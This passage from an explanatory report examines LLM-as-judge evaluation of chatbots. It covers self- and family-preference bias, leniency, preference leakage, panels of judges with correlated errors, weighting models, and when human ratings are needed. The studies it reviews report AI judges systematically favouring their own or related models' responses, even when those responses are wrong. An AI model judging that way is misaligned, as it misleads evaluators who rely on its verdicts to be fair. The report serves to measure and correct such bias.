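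The researchers had written the instructions, so they knew what to look for. The participants rated a whole week of short, repetitive chats, and several said in interviews that they didn't care whether an exercise coach was empathetic. Thirteen participants are also too few to rule out a small difference. Li and colleagues chose their scoring method because an earlier study had found that Gemini, using that method, matched experts better than crowd workers did. Lay ratings may therefore be a poor guide to whether a text contains empathetic language, but they are better evidence of whether users felt the chatbot understood them.

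The judge's scores correlated only weakly with users' opinions of the coaching. Its score for expressed warmth and concern had a correlation of 0.25 with how useful users found the advice, 0.16 with their intention to follow it, and 0.14 with their confidence that they could. The scores could confirm that the first version followed its instruction not to be empathetic, but they could not replace asking users whether the coaching helped them.

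## Judges that favour their own model family

Evaluators often use the chatbots that people want to rank as judges, so a judge may have to assess its own responses or those of a related model. Self-preference means that a judge favours its own responses more than their quality justifies. Family preference is the same bias towards models from the judge's maker or lineage. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used an early version of the self-preference definition, in which a judge scores its own text higher than other models' text although human annotators consider the two equally good.

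### What can look like self-preference

Suppose Birch also works as a judge and prefers its own answers to Alder's in 70 of 100 comparisons. Its answers may be better. If Birch gives direct scores instead, its own answers may score high because it scores every model's answers generously. Birch may also lack the knowledge to judge the question. If it gave the tenant a wrong deadline because of a gap in its legal knowledge, it can't recognise that Alder's deadline is right, and it might prefer the wrong date whoever had written it.

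Each explanation needs a different test:

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Birch's answers are better | Compare its verdicts with human votes, known correct answers or other judges' verdicts on the same responses |
| Birch is lenient with everyone | Check whether its scores exceed other judges' scores by more for its own answers than for other models' answers |
| Birch can't judge the question | Replace its wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and see whether it still prefers the wrong one |

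Many studies measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own responses and its scores for other models' responses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the Surface* that this gap mixes bias with real differences in quality. They use the verdicts of unrelated models as a proxy for quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) use a statistical model that also accounts for differences in how judges and people distribute their scores.

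### Arena's comparison with human voters

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Han and Kim, Arena, 30 September 2026) reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those same responses. Twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 that users had already voted on. Most judges favoured their own responses and those of other models in their family.

The 70% is a relative increase. If voters chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, a judge that chose them 70% more often would choose them in 68%. Voters and judges saw the same responses, so the comparison accounts for quality as users perceive it.

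Some of the increase could still come from noisy votes. In the earlier example of a judge that always picks the more popular response, Alder gets 60% of the votes but 83% of the verdicts, which is 39% more, even though the judge has no tie to Alder. A strong chatbot that judges its own popular responses could produce the same pattern without any self-preference. To rule this out, an evaluator would check whether unrelated judges choose that chatbot's responses just as often.

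The twelve judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Differences in taste among users could explain some of the disagreement. But judges should be unanimous more often when one response is clearly better, and voters should agree more often in those cases too, so the low figure makes it more likely that the judges share preferences that users don't.

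Favour for a judge's own maker isn't universal, since Claude Haiku 4.5 marked down Anthropic's chatbots in Han and Kim's own test.

### How leniency distorts the measure

The mental-health study by Keeman and Keeman shows that a lenient judge can easily appear to favour its own model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the replies from Google's model an average overall score of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call this gap a self-preference premium. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the replies from their own maker's model about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, so they report no favouritism by these two judges.

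But Gemini was lenient with every maker's replies. Across all 3,000, it averaged 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT and 3.67 for Claude. It was therefore 0.70 points above the average of the other two judges on everything, and 0.98 above it on Google's replies. Each maker's model wrote a third of the replies, so Gemini's average gap on the other two makers' replies must be

(3 × 0.70 − 0.98) / 2 = 0.56.

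Its excess for Google's replies is 0.98 − 0.56, or about 0.4 points, less than half of the reported premium.

The same calculation changes the result for Claude. The scores Claude gave were 0.64 points below the other judges' overall, but only 0.12 below on Anthropic's replies. Its average gap on other makers' replies is therefore −0.89, so its excess for its own maker is about 0.8 points. GPT's excess is about −0.1.

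Keeman and Keeman don't print the scores for every combination of judge and maker. However, they mention that Claude gave Google's replies an average of 2.68, which is enough to calculate all the gaps. The table shows each judge's average score minus the average of the other two judges:

| Judge | OpenAI's replies | Anthropic's replies | Google's replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.31 | +0.23 | −0.07 |
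| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.58 | −0.12 | −1.21 | −0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.69 | +0.43 | +0.98 | +0.70 |

Much of Claude's excess comes from its low scores for Google's replies. Its excess for Anthropic's replies is about 0.5 points when they are compared with OpenAI's alone. Google's replies seem to have been the weakest, since even Gemini scored them lower than the others (4.14 against an average of 4.77). Claude may therefore penalise weak replies more heavily, whoever wrote them. Gemini's scores for the other makers' replies were close to the maximum of 5, which left it less room to be lenient with them than with Google's.

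With only three judges, each judge's scores are part of the average used to assess the other two. If Claude favours Anthropic's replies, it raises the average to which Gemini's scores for those replies are compared, which makes Gemini's excess for Google look larger. The scores therefore can't show how biased any judge is, or that only Gemini favours its own maker.

### Changing the judge while keeping the candidate

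Pairwise comparisons remove leniency, because a judge that gives one candidate a win must give the other a loss, but they don't remove differences in quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how much these differences can distort a measure of family preference.

In one study, judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses from all four. The judges saw every pair of responses to 194 requests in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own output, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

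The obvious measure takes one judge and subtracts its average support for the other families from its support for its own. Support is the share of comparisons a family wins, with half a win when the two orders give different winners. Awuni and colleagues instead took one family's responses and compared the support from that family's judge with the average support from the other three judges:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift, in points | Obvious measure, in points |
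|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally when the win rate each gives its own family's responses is compared with the rate other judges give the same responses. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's responses about half the wins, while the other judges gave them only 42.1%. Without that comparison, Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi looks neutral, because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest. The win rates that judges gave their own families had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley–Terry strengths.

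The average lift of 6.7 points would be enough to matter when comparing closely matched chatbots. It barely changed when the researchers controlled for response length, similarity of style and the candidates' strength. Differences in quality, as measured by human labels on 248 comparisons, didn't explain it either, but the labels were a rough measure because the two annotators' agreement had a kappa of only 0.48.

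The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift drops to 3.7 points. Swapping the order of the responses changed the winner in 55% of pairs, and those pairs can't show any preference because each side gets half a win. Among pairs with a stable winner, the lift was 21.1 points, but that isn't a better estimate because these pairs came disproportionately from some judges. All four families date from 2024, and current judges may behave differently.

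Other kinds of tests give mixed results. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favoured their own and related models even when they only had to decide whether a response met each of several criteria. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found only a slight preference for stories by models from the judge's own family.

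### Do strong models deserve their own votes?

If the best model in a comparison often prefers its own answers, it may be right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual questions and programming, where the correct answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

Better problem solvers were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two kinds of accuracy. They voted for themselves more often too. To find out whether they deserved it, Chen, Wei and colleagues looked at questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly and calculated two rates:

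- The legitimate share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself that were correct.
- The harmful rate is how often the judge voted for itself when only the other model was right.

On the maths questions, 96.6% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time (its harmful rate). Stronger models generally had higher harmful rates, especially on maths and factual questions.

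A judge can have a high legitimate share without being able to recognise good answers. Suppose Birch is right on 90 of 100 such questions and Alder on the other 10. If Birch always votes for itself without reading either answer, its legitimate share is 90% and its harmful rate is 100%. Qwen's two rates imply that it was right on roughly 96% of these maths questions, so it would have had almost the same legitimate share if it had always voted for itself.

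The harmful rate has a different problem. It uses only questions that the judge answered incorrectly, and the judge may not be able to tell which answer to those questions is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) made this criticism in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper from January 2026. They keep the correct answer in place, replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and define self-preference as

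P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer).

If Birch picks its own wrong deadline 60% of the time and Cedar's wrong deadline 55% of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points. The other 55 points come from judging the question badly.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table shows the Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, where the votes of three unrelated models decided which response was worse:

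| Qwen2.5 judge | Picks its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

In this family, the smallest judges chose their own response about half the time when it was the worse one, as they would by guessing, and showed no self-preference after the correction. The larger judges made this error less often but were more biased towards themselves, since a larger share of their errors were due to their having written the response.

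The correction may go too far when models share mistakes. If Birch and Cedar both learned the same wrong deadline, Birch will prefer an answer with that deadline whichever of them wrote it, and the test will show no self-preference. The ranking would still be distorted, as in the earlier example of a judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. They measured how often a judge picked its own response in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it picked a given response in similar pairs written by other models.

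| Judge | Picks its own response | Picks a given response by another model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no significant bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

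Part of that pattern may come from how bias was measured. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same response in both orders, so it could rarely show a preference for any model. Weak judges like this appear unbiased, which makes capable judges look more biased by comparison.

The measure also can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for a style. If LongCat writes in a style that every judge likes, it will often choose its own responses, but other judges would often choose them too. The quality scores were also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same response, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal in quality.

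Together, the studies suggest that when strong models prefer their own responses, those responses are often better, but the models can still prefer them when they are wrong. An evaluator can't tell from a judge's strength whether it will favour or penalise its own responses, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a capable model and had the strongest bias against itself.

### Why a judge might favour familiar text

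A judge may recognise its own text even when the models' names are hidden. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by other models or people. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, the models' preference for that text rose or fell accordingly.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced judges' preference for their own responses by replacing a few words with synonyms. But when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the responses, the preference returned, possibly because judges also favour the content they would have written, which remains after rewording.

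A judge may also prefer text that is easy for it to predict, without recognising the author. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that each judge assigned to the words in the responses. A typical word piece had a probability of about 50% in responses from the judge's own family and 25% in other responses. When they adjusted for this difference, the statistical effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since good text might also be easier for a judge to predict.

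Asking judges to reason more is a less certain remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after long reasoning, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of an effect after correcting for difficult questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues had biased judges choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

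### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a candidate from another company because the candidate learned from the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. It can arise in three steps:

1. A developer has a strong model write thousands of example responses.
2. The developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them.
3. An evaluator uses the strong model, or a related one, to judge the student against other chatbots.

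The student may have picked up the strong model's phrasing, layout and habits as well as its knowledge. A judge that favours these features will rate the student above an equally good chatbot trained on other data. Li, Sun and colleagues found this bias across several models and benchmarks, and consider it harder to detect than the biases reported in earlier studies.

A judge's bias towards related models is hard to detect because a candidate's name may not reveal the connection. An evaluator who avoids judges from the candidates' makers would still miss a candidate that one company trained on outputs from another company's judge, and developers don't always disclose where their training data came from.

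Researchers can isolate this bias by training two copies of one model on responses from different teachers and having both teachers judge the results. Suppose judge A wrote the training responses for Alder and judge B wrote those for Cedar. Judge A prefers Alder in 58% of comparisons, judge B prefers it in 46%, and human voters are evenly split. Both judges read the same responses, so a difference in quality can't explain the 12-point gap between the judges. Compared with the human voters, each judge appears to favour its own student, A by 8 points and B by 4. An evaluator who used only judge A would have concluded that Alder was better.

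## Panels of several judges

An evaluator who doesn't know which judge to trust can use several and combine their judgments. If the judges come from different developers, their differing preferences should offset any one judge's preference for long responses or for responses from its own model family.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early case for panels. They compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking of chatbots had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the Chatbot Arena ranking. The figure was 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.68 to 0.73 for the panel's individual members. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

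GPT-4 was a fairly weak baseline, though. In a test on factual questions, its kappa with human annotators rose from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's 0.76, when the researchers told it not to overthink. In another test, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. A cheap panel can therefore outperform one large judge, but these results don't show that its members make independent mistakes.

### Why correlated votes count for less

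The argument for panels resembles the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Nine independent judges that are each right on 70% of items would reach the right majority verdict on 90%, but if they always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right on only 70%.

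Most panels lie between these extremes. Suppose each judge's error has variance v. The average of n independent errors has variance v / n, but if the errors have an average correlation of r, the variance is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

A smaller panel of m independent judges would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

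With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99, or about two votes. However many judges an evaluator adds, the result stays below 1/r:

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

### Nine judges, two effective votes

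In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven makers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge took four tests of 1,000 items. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for a short story. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three tests, and the majority label counted as correct. The fourth test, RewardBench, is closest to chatbot evaluation because the judge chooses between two responses.

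Kohli also simulated judges with the same error patterns at each of three levels of difficulty, but with independent mistakes. The table compares the accuracy of the real panel, its best member and the simulated panel:

| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
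| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best judge. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Different prompts and a higher temperature hardly changed the correlation between the judges' errors, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

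Using judges from different makers helped little. On MNLI, the correlation between two judges was on average only 0.05 higher when they came from the same maker. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different makers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each maker was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

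Kohli calculates the number of "effective votes" from whether each judge's label was right or wrong, averaging the correlation of these errors over all 36 pairs of judges. The number describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so a panel with two effective votes isn't necessarily as accurate as a vote between two judges. Items that are hard for everyone also raise the correlation. When Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random, the formula gave only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, even though the draws for each item were independent. The fair comparison for the nine judges' two effective votes is therefore roughly four to six, not nine.

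Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show how much a panel's worth depends on how it is defined. When they scored errors as right or wrong, their 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same three sentence tasks. When they measured how closely the panel's spread of labels matched the spread among a hundred people, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied the judges' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The lowest range is the relevant one for an evaluator who only wants a majority verdict.

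Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by a Qwen3 judge, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Using five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges on problems with known answers. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge. Debates between judges scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below their strongest participant.

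### Ways of combining judges

A majority vote suits verdicts, and a mean suits scores. Verga and colleagues used a majority for right-or-wrong grading but averaged the five-point results on Arena-Hard, where three judges often produced no majority. The choice can change the winner. Suppose three judges score the answers about the deposit, and only the third knows the legal deadline:

| Judge | Alder | Birch |
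|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 4.00 |

Two of the three judges score Birch higher, but Alder has the higher mean. Averaging lets one judge with a large score difference outweigh two with small ones. This helps when that judge has detected a real error and hurts when its scores reflect an unusual bias. Averaging also gives more influence to judges that use the whole scale than to judges whose scores fall in a narrow range. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on six sets of scored texts, and each rule came closer to the human scores on three sets.

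An evaluator can also give better judges more weight. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items, and also tried Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each rater's error patterns from the ratings alone. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. For direct scores, *AGORA* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability without human labels.

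Another option is to use a different judge for each criterion. In the mental-health study by Keeman and Keeman, GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the psychologist on boundaries and Claude came closest on empathy. But Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who can we trust?* that a single weight per judge was often sufficient for all the criteria in their tests. Their method learns the weights from the judges' own comparisons, so it can fail to detect when a judge is consistent on a criterion but disagrees with people. Choosing the right judge for a criterion requires enough human ratings to make it unlikely that the choice is due to luck.

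### A ranking model that weighs each judge

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. This number, the judge's discrimination g, determines how strongly the judge responds to differences between chatbots. In terms of the strengths used earlier, the model is

P(judge prefers i to j) = s_i^g / (s_i^g + s_j^g).

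With g = 1, this is the ordinary model. For Alder, Birch and Cedar, with strengths of 6, 4 and 1, other values give these probabilities:

| Discrimination g | Alder beats Birch | Alder beats Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 71% |
| 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 2 | 69% | 97% |

A judge with discrimination g = 0 picks at random. The fitting procedure needs no human labels, because it finds the strengths and discriminations that together make all the observed verdicts most probable. A judge whose verdicts fit the emerging ranking gets a high g and more influence over that ranking, while one whose verdicts look random gets a g near zero.

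The researchers chose 20 judges, from small models such as Mistral 7B to large ones such as Qwen3 235B. They used all 20 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, where the fitted scores rose with the existing ratings. This doesn't show that the weights helped, because the paper prints weighted and unweighted results for five chatbots, and the two models ranked them in nearly the same order.

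In a more informative comparison with human votes, ten of the judges compared responses by 20 older chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 without weights and 0.996 with them. Three swaps between neighbours in a ranking of 20 chatbots would produce the higher figure. The weights also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was far smaller than the margin of error.

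In another test, the panel had six judges the researchers considered weak and two they considered strong. The estimated discriminations ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, and the two strong judges had the highest values. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference was the weighted model's own ranking from the full data, so the test shows that the method can recover its usual result from a poor panel. It does not show whether that result matches human opinion.

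Xu, Tan and colleagues also report that weighting narrowed the confidence intervals, from an average width of 0.211 to 0.185 on a new dataset of 45 chatbots. This doesn't mean that the weighted model separates the chatbots better, because its scores are also on a smaller scale. They ran from −1.09 to 0.75, compared with −1.26 to 0.95 for the unweighted model, so the range shrank by about 17% while the intervals shrank by about 12%.

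### Preferences that all the judges share

A judge's discrimination measures how well its verdicts fit the panel's ranking, which may be wrong. Suppose Alder is the better chatbot, but two of three judges favour Birch's bulleted layout and prefer Alder in only 40% of comparisons. The third judge ignores layout and prefers Alder in 60%. The model fits these verdicts best by ranking Birch first and setting the third judge's discrimination near zero, so the only judge without the layout bias has almost no influence on the ranking.

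If all three judges added the same bonus for layout, their verdicts would match those of unbiased judges who had seen better replies from Birch. No method that uses only the verdicts can distinguish these cases. The same applies to scores. For example, all three judges in Keeman and Keeman's study rated the self-harm reply far higher for empathy than the psychologist did.

Methods that look for shared biases need an additional assumption. *CARE* splits the pattern of correlations among judges' scores into a few hidden factors and treats the strongest as quality and the others as biases. On a set of peer reviews, one of the bias factors had a correlation of 0.49 with length. Zhao and colleagues reported lower errors than the simpler rules on all six sets of scored texts. On Chatbot Arena, one version of the method matched 58.0% of human preferences, compared with 55.1% for the mean. But if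 judges agree more about layout than about quality, the method will treat layout as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to pull each judge's scores towards the average of all judges. This raised the judges' average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new requests. The method works when the judges' biases point in different directions, but the researchers acknowledge that it could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

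Judges can agree closely and still share a bias. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave diagnoses similar scores, but their average was consistently stricter than that of expert panels. Without the experts' scores, this agreement would have looked like accuracy. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, allows for shared bias by estimating its probability together with the probability that a label is correct.

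### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel is most useful when an evaluator has no human ratings to help find the best judge. In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and the average judge on 67.5%, so using the panel was clearly better than picking a judge at random. A panel also limits the damage from choosing one bad judge. In Han and Kim's test, a second judge helped mainly by removing Luna's mistakes. An evaluator who knows that one judge is clearly better may do worse by adding others. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 percentage points.

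Two or three judges provide most of the benefit of a panel. At the MNLI correlation of 0.39, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, five to 2.0 and nine to 2.2. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that two judges were enough to reduce the average error in sentiment and toxicity ratings, and that using more than three added little. The error fell further when the judges also used different prompts and scales.

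The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, although the new members ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy. The judges who were removed were accurate but made much the same mistakes as the rest of the panel. Finding such replacements requires human labels.

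Adding requests usually improves a ranking's precision more than adding judges does. Suppose an evaluator can afford 3,000 calls at the same price. One judge can assess 3,000 requests, while three judges can each assess the same 1,000, which at a correlation of 0.39 is equivalent to about 1,700 independent verdicts. The panel is the better choice if the main worry is one judge's bias, or if the evaluator has only 1,000 requests. Xu, Tan and colleagues found that when judges were weighted and comparisons were few, adding judges could make the ranking worse because each judge provided too little data.

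Disagreement within a panel helps identify uncertain verdicts. On MNLI, the majority was right on 90.9% of items when all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% when they didn't. A split can also mean that people disagree about the item, though the correlation between disagreement among judges and disagreement among people was only 0.30. Unanimous verdicts were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. It may be weaker still for chatbot responses, since voters in Arena's study often disagreed with twelve unanimous judges.

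Some evaluators use disagreement as a filter. *Mitigating AI Risks in Computing Education via LLM-Driven Lecture Video Curation* (2026) accepts the average of three judges' scores only if they are all within one point of each other on a five-point scale. This catches a judge that strongly favours its own model's responses, but not a bias that all three judges share. It would also reject Birch's scores of 5, 5 and 2, where the 2 came from the only judge that had the correct deadline. Such cases are worth reading before they are discarded, because leaving them out would make the ranking depend more on requests that are easy to judge.

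## Using judges together with human ratings

Human raters can expose a bias that every judge on a panel shares. Their ratings are expensive, so an evaluator has to decide which conclusions need them. A judge substitutes for human raters when its scores alone support the conclusion, and complements them when the evaluator also uses human ratings to check its scores, correct them or settle the question.

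### Which conclusions need human ratings

Screening is the task where judges can best substitute for human raters. Suppose a developer has 40 versions of a chatbot and wants people to test the best five. Many of the weak versions will be far behind, and judges usually rank two versions correctly when the gap in quality is large. Mistakes also do little harm, since the human testers will notice a poor finalist, and it matters little if the sixth-best version replaces the fifth. The main danger is a bias related to the way the versions differ. If half of them use bullet points, a judge biased toward bullet points may give them all five places.

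A judge can also detect regressions, which are drops in quality after an update. The developer has each new version answer the same requests and scores the answers with the same judge. The judge's leniency cancels out when the two versions' scores are compared, and a false alarm only wastes the time someone spends reading some responses. But the judge's error doesn't cancel out when an update changes a feature that biases its scores. A version that writes twice as much may score higher even though its advice is worse, so people should read a sample of responses after any update that changes the style.

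Close rankings usually need human ratings because a small bias can decide them. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5's win rate on the Arena-Hard leaderboard was 79% under one judge and 49% under another. This moved it from second place to eighth, although the reported margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 points. Judges might still be able to replace human raters even for close rankings, since the two best judges in Han and Kim's test needed fewer comparisons than the voters did. But the other three judges got some clear winners wrong, and only the votes showed which judges to trust.

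Human ratings matter most for sensitive criteria such as empathy, on which judges agreed poorly with a psychologist. A chatbot's average score can be good even when a few of its replies are dangerous. A judge can help find those replies by searching far more conversations than people could read, as long as people rate the ones it flags and a sample of the ones it doesn't.

### Checking a judge before relying on it

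Some faults in a judge show up without human ratings. DeShong and colleagues checked their five judges for the dental hygiene coach in several stages, so that experts would later have to assess only the promising judges. They first looked for missing, invalid or constant scores. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for instruction following in four of the six test conditions, so those scores can't separate good responses from bad ones.

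Thirty-five responses ran until they reached the length limit, and nearly all of them contained repeated, unrelated or invented text after the advice. Four judges scored these responses much lower for relevance than complete ones. The fifth, Granite 4.2 30B, gave them an average of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for complete responses. Evaluators can test a judge by adding broken responses like these.

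The next stage compared the three local judges with the two commercial ones. Granite failed this stage because, on six of seven criteria, it agreed with the commercial judges less than they agreed with each other. The judges also differed in strictness far more than the two coaching models differed in quality. One model's correctness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, while the gap between the two models was at most 0.04 under any one judge.

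DeShong and colleagues have proposed a final stage but not carried it out. Experts would grade responses without seeing the judges' scores, and a judge would pass if its agreement with the experts was not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. This rule is easier to pass when there are few ratings, because the uncertainty is then so large that even a poor judge is hard to distinguish from an expert.

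Lagonsin reports that Google's auditing guidance of October 2026 advises teams to repeat the same judgment to see whether the score changes, compare the judge with human experts, and use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion. For the comparison with experts, Google recommends measures that correct for chance. If 95 of 100 responses are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses every bad response, and its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.

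Another Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, advises developers not to trust a judge until it consistently agrees with people on a set of 30 to 50 examples. A set that small can reveal a badly written prompt. But if the judge agrees with people on 85% of 40 examples, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the set can't reveal a small bias that could reverse a close ranking.

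### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator then leaves out each person in turn and takes four steps:

1. For each item, count how many of the remaining people gave the same verdict as the judge, and how many gave the same verdict as the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the other people's scores.
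2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. A draw counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result, with a correction for testing several people.

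The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose a judge does at least as well as an expert on 78 of 100 items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 84. The 20-point allowance for experts means the judge only has to beat 64%, and its 14-point lead over that threshold is significant (p = 0.013 before the correction). With the 10-point allowance for crowd workers, it would have to beat 74%, and a 4-point lead would not be significant. The size of the allowance is a financial rather than a statistical decision, and it can let a judge pass even if it is slightly worse than the person it replaces.

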